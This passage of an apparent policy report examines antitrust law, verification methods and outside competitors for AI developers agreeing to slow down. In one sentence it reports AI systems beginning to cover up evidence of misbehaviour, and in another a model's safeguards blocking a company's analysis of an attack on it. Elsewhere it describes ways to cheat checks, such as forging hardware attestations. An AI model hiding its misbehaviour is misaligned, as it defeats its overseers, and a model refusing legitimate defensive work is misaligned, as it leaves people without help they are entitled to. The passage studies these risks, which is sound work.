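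The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. On 23 February 2026 the Justice Department (2026) and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a replacement, and in July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still working on it. Felstead wants new guidelines to include an explicit safe harbour for AI safety research, or at least a statement that the rule of reason applies to such research.

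According to Mondaq, a 2014 policy statement by the two agencies explains that properly designed sharing of technical cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. This offers some reassurance to developers who share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but the statement doesn't cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that Stanley Woodward, who is running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update this guidance for AI.

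The Department does not appear to have issued new guidance on AI safety by mid-November. Most experts in the Chamber's survey, published on November 17, were still asking for it.

Meanwhile, a developer can ask the Antitrust Division whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The Division answers in a business review letter, a process it relaunched on 8 July. Deputy Assistant Attorney General Dina Kallay announced the relaunch, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026). Northfield and Calder could describe their joint laboratory, including its 90-day limit, and get an answer before they start.

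It is unclear how long the answer would hold. Less than a month after the relaunch, the Division withdrew a letter it had given a shareholder advisory firm in 1987. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, take the two events together as showing the value and limits of such guidance. According to the Department, as reported in A&O Shearman's *DOJ Withdraws Longstanding Business Review Letter Issued to Institutional Shareholder Services* (2026), a letter states only what the Division intends on the day it is written. It doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented *Buist*. The Division's leadership is also unsettled. Its acting head left in June, and in late November the nominee for the permanent job was still waiting for a Senate vote.

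### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei asked in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied within days, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He meant that the companies were asking for barriers against competitors.

Two enforcers from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the Commission before Ferguson, wrote that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, said companies don't have to coordinate to make safe products, and the law already permits legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Woodward took a similar view but offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a specific concern. By mid-September, none had asked for a meeting.

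AI companies later asked for more than Amodei had. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

The officials are largely right about safety conversations, since existing law leaves a lot of room for sharing vulnerabilities and testing models. Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller makes the same point in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. But the officials' answer doesn't settle whether rivals may slow down together, which is what the companies most need to know. Under the cases above, a joint slowdown is probably not allowed.

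Ferguson's suspicion of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption has some logic. If Congress imposed Amodei's waiting period, developers wouldn't need an exemption to obey it, since Felstead notes that a pause required by law doesn't violate antitrust rules. They would need one only to agree on a pause before such a law took effect, or on limits stricter than it required.

Congress could also write a narrow exemption. Felstead supports the Law Reform Institute's draft Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, which would let companies exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or mitigate a frontier model risk. The agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The draft doesn't mention limits on training, so developers that relied on it to coordinate a slowdown would have to argue that holding back is a form of "assistance".

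Most of the Chamber's experts distrust this route. One said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another feared that technology would soon make a statute obsolete. Congress is open to exemptions, though. In late September, the Senate voted 77 to 22 for one covering college sports.

### Europe and Britain

An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe, where they also sell their models. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". The European Commission doesn't need to prove a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes, in a discussion of pricing software, that a concerted practice or an exchange of information can be enough.

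In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission treated this agreement not to compete on a technical improvement as a cartel, even though the companies had not fixed prices. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

Article 101(3) allows an otherwise illegal agreement that meets four conditions:

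- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction is indispensable to that benefit.
- The companies can't eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

European competition law is more open to safety justifications than American law is. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement in which washing machine makers with more than 90% of European sales promised to stop producing their least efficient models. The Commission counted the environmental benefits to society as well as the savings on customers' electricity bills. Developers could cite that decision in support of a joint promise not to release models that fail a safety test.

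A general slowdown would be harder to justify. The developers would have to show that nothing milder would work, and that they still competed on price and service while limiting capability. They would also have to judge for themselves whether the agreement qualified for an exemption, since companies can no longer notify the Commission and wait for one. The Commission may not be receptive. The headline of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that its top enforcer sees competition as a way to reduce risk.

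British law has a similar prohibition and the same four conditions. The Competition and Markets Authority has gone further than the Commission on climate change. Under its 2023 guidance, companies can count the benefits of a climate agreement to all British consumers, and the Authority invites them to discuss their plans with it informally first. The guidance covers environmental agreements, but the Authority could take the same approach to AI.

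Ministers can act faster by excluding an agreement from the prohibition for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy, as they did in 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate supplies during the pandemic. Burnham's government could use this power to let AI companies agree to a slowdown without a new Act of Parliament, but the exclusion would protect them only from British competition law, and American subscribers could still sue.

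## Checking that rivals keep their word

Even if the law allowed companies to slow down together, each would still need a way to check whether its rivals were doing so. The main deterrent to cheating is that the others will start racing again, and they can't respond that way until they notice the cheating.

### What a late discovery costs

The condition for restraint in a repeated prisoner's dilemma assumed that rivals notice cheating after one round. Suppose instead that a breach goes unnoticed for *L* rounds. The cheat earns *T* in each of those rounds and *P* ever after, while a careful company earns *R* throughout. Staying careful is at least as good when

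δ^*L* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is one half, which gives these thresholds:

| Rounds before rivals notice | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

Suppose each round lasts a month and a company values future gains as much as present ones. If the company expects to get away with cheating for four months, it will stay careful only if it believes each month that the race has at least an 84% chance of still being open the next month.

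Rivals could realistically take about four months to learn that a developer has trained a new model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found three unreleased models at Anthropic, the first of which finished training in July. METR published its report on 5 November. Anthropic hadn't promised to disclose these models, but rivals who judged its progress by its public releases would have underestimated it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of lag makes pacing harder to sustain.

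Unannounced inspections help. If inspectors have a chance *q* of catching a breach in each round, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *R* + *q*(*R* − *P*))

With *q* = 25%, the threshold is 0.80. Inspectors then take four rounds on average to catch cheating, but this random delay works slightly better than a fixed lag of four rounds because they might catch it immediately. Inspectors also have to avoid false alarms, because companies that retaliate over one destroy an agreement that everyone was keeping.

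### Which promises are easy to check

| Promise | Evidence an outsider needs | What a company could still conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report | The report | Bad results, or weak reasoning behind a confident conclusion |
| Release no model before a given date | The public launch | Use of the model inside the company |
| Keep training below a compute limit | Chip inventories, electricity use, cloud bills and records of what each cluster ran | A run at an undeclared site, or one large run recorded as several small ones |
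| Wait before using a new model in research | Records of who used the model and for what | Capability research labelled as safety work |
| Meet a standard of care during training | Training data, intermediate versions of the model, monitoring records and staff | Problems that nobody looked for |

The promises that are easiest to check do the least to slow a race. Even judging a published report may require an expert with inside access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that rated the risk from automated research as very low, and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. METR had also seen non-public material. For an earlier review of Anthropic's risk reporting, it used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

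### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any pacing commitment. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six are doing.

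OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is much narrower.

| Arrangement | Subject | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to that of an employee, with the exceptions above | Anthropic has no veto; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
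| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Limited to this investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Selected models, training data and records for four months; staff approved in advance | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
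| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and staff for six weeks | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's work at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in a single run, the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that this looks like contract work.

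These terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

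As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a bigger problem for any agreement, because even excellent assessments could leave Anthropic unable to tell whether OpenAI had kept a promise to slow down.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks, though it concedes the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. But METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners must keep most of theirs confidential.

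Banks also get far more examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security consultant Jacob Krell says "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because reading everything an employee can read would take most of their time. Even a large team can miss a great deal. JPMorgan had about 65 resident examiners from one regulator alone in 2012, when its London traders lost more than $6 billion on positions the bank had not properly reported to that regulator.

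AI can help evaluators get through more material, but it isn't yet reliable enough. The three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

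An evaluator may also find a problem but be unable to get it fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in 2023. METR has even less power than those supervisors, because it can't order Anthropic to do anything. This may matter less in an agreement among rivals, since the other companies can respond to a breach by speeding up again. They mainly need an evaluator to tell them about the breach quickly.

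### Independence and trade secrets

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Anthropic also pays Accenture. Anthropic wants the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR uses its own money. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, according to its *Updates*.

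*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, objects that METR's funding is not independent either, because part of it comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but that doesn't fully answer a complaint about personal ties.

METR's conduct is better evidence. Two weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing, METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by METR's Ajeya Cotra that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety framework. A cynic could answer that news of fast progress also attracts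 investors. An agreement could reduce such doubts by letting each signatory reject evaluators its rivals propose. Calder, for example, could refuse one with close ties to Northfield.

Companies' main objection to evaluators is that they could leak trade secrets. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful for its November report, which leaves readers more dependent on METR's judgement than METR would like. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the acceleration in AI development could show other developers how to go faster. That risk is a good reason to withhold this particular evidence.

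The fear of leaks is reasonable too. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive to small internal groups, but it still reported two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

Checking an agreement usually requires publishing much less than METR's report disclosed. Calder only needs to know whether Northfield kept its promise, not how Northfield trains its models, and an evaluator can publish a yes or a no without the evidence. Calder then has to trust the evaluator, so the choice of evaluator matters even more.

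The American Conservative also compares open books at AI companies to the published rates that railway cartels wanted, which made it easy to catch members that secretly cut prices. Verification makes harmful agreements more stable as well as useful ones, so evaluators should report only on the agreed limits, and never on prices, customers or product plans.

### Counting computing power

An inspector can check a limit on training compute without seeing the model. The number of operations in a training run is at most

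number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Suppose Northfield promises to keep every run below 10²⁶ operations. If its cluster has 50,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training achieves 40% of that speed, the cluster would take about 58 days to reach the limit. An inspector who knows that the cluster spent most of each month serving customers can rule out a larger run there. An inspector could also estimate compute by multiplying the model's parameter count by the amount of training data and then by six, but a company that keeps its architecture secret may not reveal that count.

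Much of the evidence needed to check compliance already exists. Chip sales leave invoices, and a large computing cluster draws tens of megawatts of power. Cloud companies' records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Anthropic buys computing power from SpaceX, so a direct competitor already has some of this information about Anthropic.

It is harder to tell what the chips were used for. Reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of answers to practice problems, which can look much like answering customers. A company can also speed up its AI development without using more chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it considers that figure very uncertain. Companies could therefore obey a compute limit while recursive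 self-improvement continued.

### Training logs and secure hardware

A developer can use a training log to show what a cluster was doing. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and gives an outside verifier a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy. The verifier later picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and checks that the result matches the later copy.

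Suppose Northfield divides a run into 1,000 intervals and falsifies 50 of them. If the verifier repeats 60 at random, it has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false interval (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), using 6% of the original computing power. But chips don't always produce exactly the same result twice, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, which leaves some room for cheating. The verifier also can't use a log to detect a second run that the developer never recorded. To rule out such a run, it needs the chip count to show that no spare chips were available.

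Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed methods for checking what data a model was trained on in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), but tested them on models far smaller than today's. Ordinary logs may also need protection from the AI systems themselves. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should treat the tools that record the systems' activity as critical to security.

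Secure hardware could let an outsider test a model without seeing it. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer designed so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The developer puts in the model, the evaluator puts in a test, and only the result comes out. The hardware also signs a statement of exactly which program it ran, so neither side can secretly substitute another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) describes a working prototype that was used to test Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had already published.

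Developers often control the machines, which makes these signed statements less trustworthy. *TEE.fail* (2025) showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract its secret keys with less than $1,000 of equipment and use them to forge the statements. Manufacturers generally don't promise protection against such attacks. A developer would have physical access in its own data centre, so the hardware would also need seals, cameras or resident inspectors.

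None of these methods is ready to verify a slowdown alone. Metering and cloud records work today, but no organization has the right to collect them from every developer. Replayed training logs and secure tests have worked at small scale. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI development. Three use chips or devices attached to them, and the other three rely on people. Many of the technologies needed for the chip-based methods have yet to be built or tested against determined cheating.

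### Employees as a source

A secret training run needs many people to keep quiet. If 200 employees know about a breach and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given month, the chance that at least one reveals it that month is 87%. If only five know, the chance is 5%. Staff are therefore a good safeguard against a large hidden run, but not against a manager who labels a capability project as safety work.

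California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects some of these employees. It covers staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and lets them report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to people inside the company who can act on it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law doesn't clearly protect an engineer who tells a competitor that her employer broke a private agreement, especially if the breach caused no immediate danger. The signatories could fill this gap by releasing their staff from confidentiality when they report a suspected breach to the shared evaluator.

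Without such a promise, people may stay silent. thezvi reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was justified, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor. All three have since criticized the new arrangements. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly.

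Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. California doesn't enforce most non-compete clauses, so an engineer can leave Northfield and start at Calder the next day. She still can't legally bring trade secrets with her, and Calder can't rely on someone leaving at the right moment. But a long-running breach is riskier for Northfield because someone who knows about it might leave.

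### What it would take to check a waiting period

Anthropic's 14-day wait, and the 60- to 90-day version that Amodei wants Congress to require, show how these methods would have to fit together. In the earlier 60-day example, Northfield couldn't use its new model for capability research from 1 March until 30 April. To confirm that it complied, an evaluator would need to see:

1. **When the wait began.** Models improve throughout training, so Northfield could delay declaring the model finished while its researchers used an intermediate version.
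2. **Whether the rule covers the model.** The evaluator needs test results for the new model and its predecessor, and a definition of "significantly more capable".
3. **Every copy.** This includes copies under other names and smaller models that Northfield trained on the new one's answers.
4. **Every use.** The evaluator needs a log of which employees and automated systems used the model, and for which tasks.
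5. **What happened to the results.** Code from a permitted project could end up in a forbidden one.

Secure logs could settle most of the first, third and fourth points, but not what counts as safety research. Suppose a researcher uses the new model to find tasks in which an AI can cheat to get a high score. Removing those tasks makes the next model more honest, and also better at programming because training no longer rewards it for faking solutions. Northfield can sincerely call this safety work while Calder calls it capability work, so even an evaluator who reads every record will have to make a judgement.

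The rule would be easier to check if it depended on where the work goes instead of why someone did it. Northfield could use the new model for any safety research it liked, but nothing the model produced could enter the code or data for the next model until 30 April. An evaluator could check this mostly from the records of changes to that code and data. But useful safety fixes would also have to wait, unless the evaluator approved exceptions. Researchers could also still remember what they had learned and apply it themselves.

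Amodei's essay says an evaluator could judge where safety work ends and capability work begins but, as Tech Trenches notes, it doesn't say that anyone is checking the 14-day wait or logging which jobs use the new model. METR could do this under its current agreement if Anthropic's records are good enough, but it would have to report faster than it did in the autumn. Its study of Anthropic's research began on 12 August and appeared on 5 November, 85 days later. At that pace, six consecutive 14-day waits could pass before a rival learned that Anthropic had broken the first.

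## Developers who stay outside

Inspections by evaluators and agreements to slow down apply only to the companies that accept them. Members of an agreement to slow down could lose their lead to a frontier rival that declined to join, a follower a few months behind, or a newcomer attracted by the opportunity their restraint creates. The time members can gain depends mainly on how close the nearest outsider is.

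### Who has joined what

None of the existing voluntary schemes limits how fast companies develop AI, so membership is only a rough guide to who might join a slowdown. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists its signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, promising shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but setting no shared limits on risk.

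| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | White House Accord | EU code | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SpaceXAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | No |
| Mistral | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | No | No | No | No |

Some developers outside an agreement may never have been invited to join. Meta openly declined to sign the EU code, which it said went further than the law. It declined even though signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. SpaceXAI agreed to sign only the chapter on safety and security, as The Standard reported in *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It objected to other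 parts, including the copyright rules. Both companies must still obey the AI Act.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate safety pledge organized by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. The pledge resembles the 2023 White House commitments, and neither sets a level of risk at which a company must stop.

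Chinese developers have been more reluctant to sign European texts. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a Chinese analysis, notes that about 190 organizations had signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content by August, but none of the leading Chinese model developers had. It suggests that signing could help them win European customers but might also prompt Beijing to restrict the export of their most advanced models.

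### What a lead is worth

Suppose the members of an agreement lead the nearest outsider by *L* months, measured by how long the outsider would need to reach their current level. The members slow to a fraction *r* of their former speed and the outsider keeps its own. The lead then shrinks by 1 − *r* months every month, so the outsider catches up after *L*/(1 − *r*) months. In that time the members make only *rL*/(1 − *r*) months' worth of progress. The delay they have gained is

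*L*/(1 − *r*) − *rL*/(1 − *r*) = *L*

| Members' speed | Caught after, with a 3-month lead | With a 6-month lead | With a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 0% (full stop) | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| **Delay gained at any speed** | **3 months** | **6 months** | **12 months** |

A gentle slowdown lasts longer than a full stop but gains the members no more time in total. They can also use their lead only once, because after the outsider catches up, any further slowing lets it pull ahead. If the members want to keep two months of a six-month lead, they can gain only four months.

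A single American rival that stays outside can therefore do more damage to an agreement than all the Chinese developers together. If the rival is three months behind the members, they gain only three months, and if it is level with them, they gain no time.

The speed *r* differs from the share of computing power that members still spend on research. In Gan's calibration, quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace, so halving it would leave members at about 71% of their former speed. To halve their speed, they would have to cut research computing power by three quarters.

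The value of the extra months depends on how well developers use them. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level of effort reduces the danger still ahead by about 8%. Six months would reduce it by about 40% and a year by about 64%, leaving aside the risk of running existing models in the meantime. The extra months help only if the outsider adopts the new safety methods. Otherwise it can reach the same dangerous capabilities later with the same poor safeguards.

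### How far behind the followers are

Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are six to 12 months behind is recent, but he isn't a neutral judge, since a long lead makes his proposals look safer. Independent estimates are older. In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. In October 2025, it had estimated that open-weight models lagged by about three months on average. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify the models.

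Epoch measured how long followers took to match the leaders' combined score on many benchmarks. Both estimates predate Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. In July, Transformer judged that K3 still trailed the American frontier but that China might be catching up (*DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*).

These figures could understate the lead because they compare only released models, and METR found three unreleased ones at Anthropic alone. A model trained on a leading model's answers may also match that model's test scores without being as good at unfamiliar work. But Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, which would shorten the lead.

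For a newcomer, the open-weight lag matters most, because newcomers can start from a downloaded model. Pipeline's *NVIDIA Launches Nemotron Coalition* describes a group of eight developers, including Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab, that will work with Nvidia on an open model for others to adapt. There is no sign that the group formed in response to anyone's restraint, but its model could save newcomers a great deal of work.

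### How outsiders respond to a slowdown

The calculation so far assumes that outsiders keep their speed. Outsiders who copy the leaders or learn from them should slow down when the leaders do. Suppose a share *c* of the outsiders' progress comes from the leaders and falls in proportion to the leaders' speed. The delay then grows from *L* to *L*/(1 − *c*). With a six-month lead, the delay would be eight months if *c* is a quarter and 12 months if *c* is a half. The effect might take a while to appear, because a follower six months behind still has six months of the leaders' work to learn from.

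Nobody knows how large *c* is. American officials have accused Moonshot of building Kimi by distillation, but Transformer says it is unclear how much of the model's ability came from copying and how much from its developers' own ideas. Leaders can try to limit what rivals learn from them. Reuters reports that OpenAI's December deal to keep supplying SpaceX's coding tool includes stronger protections on the use of the models' outputs.

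Restraint can also speed up outsiders. If the members run at half speed while an outsider gains enough staff, chips and customers to go 25% faster, a six-month lead gains the members only four months.

- **Customers:** Huxiu describes two companies that cut their running costs by more than 90% by switching to DeepSeek's models, one of them from Claude. European companies also became warier of American suppliers after Washington briefly imposed export controls on Anthropic's frontier models in June. Customers can evidently move quickly, but they moved because of price and fear of losing access. Whether they would leave over a slower release schedule is a separate question.
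- **Chips:** Export controls stop Chinese developers from simply buying the chips that members no longer need. An American outsider could buy them. SpaceX also has a more direct option, since it rents computing power to Anthropic and can end that deal early.
- **Staff:** There seems to be no estimate of how many researchers would leave a company because it slowed down. Some might prefer to join one, if Amodei is right about what attracts recruits.

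In theory, either effect could be stronger. In Gan's model with three labs, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With four labs, the prize has to be worth more than eight times what each lab keeps.

### Ways to bring outsiders in

A minimum participation rule, such as the signature threshold in an assurance contract, can set a minimum combined size for the members as well as a minimum number. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. An AI agreement could require that signatories together hold, say, 80% of the computing power used for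 frontier training, though this would give the largest developer a veto. Restricting trade with outsiders would be difficult without government help, because companies that jointly refused to supply an outsider could face an antitrust case for a boycott.

A national law would bind domestic rivals that refuse to sign an agreement. If the law works, the lead that matters is the one over Chinese developers, which is longer than the lead over domestic rivals. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power could stop a dangerous project, but it wouldn't set a common pace for other projects.

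A country's laws can also reach foreign developers that want to sell there. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August. It is reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). An open licence doesn't exempt the most advanced models from the safety rules, but if a model turns out to be dangerous, no regulator can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

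Export controls can lengthen the lead or slow the follower. The best evidence that they work comes from leaked comments to investors by Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He said he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Liang may have had reasons to stress the shortage to investors, but little reason to help the case for American controls.

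Developers also get around the controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Kimi was almost certainly trained on advanced Nvidia chips that Moonshot had smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that shipments of such chips to Thailand and four other countries now need a licence, with an exemption for companies based in the United States.

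These controls give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, which would weaken the controls in the long run. They also make cooperation harder. China threatened countermeasures against the November rule just before the two presidents met.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the US and Chinese governments could bind the leading developers and their closest followers at once. In late September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Stan (*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

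Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Business Standard, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026). At the meeting, Xi called for coordination on safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to the state-run Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

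None of this limits training or releases. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough in Shenzhen. Trump said there that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The incident channel could still be useful, since a warning about escaped agents helps both countries whether or not they slow down. Shared testing methods would matter more for pacing, because a joint limit needs a test that both sides accept.

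Amodei's plan to coordinate with China on safety conflicts to some extent with his plan to keep export controls, because the controls are meant to preserve the US lead that makes China reluctant to agree to a freeze while it is behind. Washington could also use the controls as a bargaining chip, if it were willing to relax them in return for limits it could verify.

### Competition from newcomers and open models

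Critics of pacing value outsiders and think these remedies would shut them out. The American Conservative argues that rules written around the leading developers would burden newcomers and open models, while coordination with China would restrain cheap Chinese competitors. The leaders could then spend less on training without worrying that a more ambitious rival would overtake them.

Exempting small companies wouldn't fully solve this problem. According to the magazine, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations to keep prices up during the Great Depression and tried to limit the plan to companies with at least 50 employees. An exemption lets small companies survive, but they may face the full burden just as they start to threaten the leaders.

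Its best example is the July attack on Hugging Face. The company couldn't use Claude to analyse the attack because of the model's cybersecurity safeguards, so it used GLM, an open model from China's Z.ai. A limit on new frontier training wouldn't have made GLM unavailable, but a broad ban on publishing model weights might have. Lawmakers could therefore keep existing open models available and restrict only the release of new ones that fail a dangerous-capability test. Defenders would still be worse off, because they would lose access to the strongest open models.

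Openness could even slow a race, according to Gan's model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep their best ideas private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings to catch up.

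## Pressure from investors, insurers and compute providers

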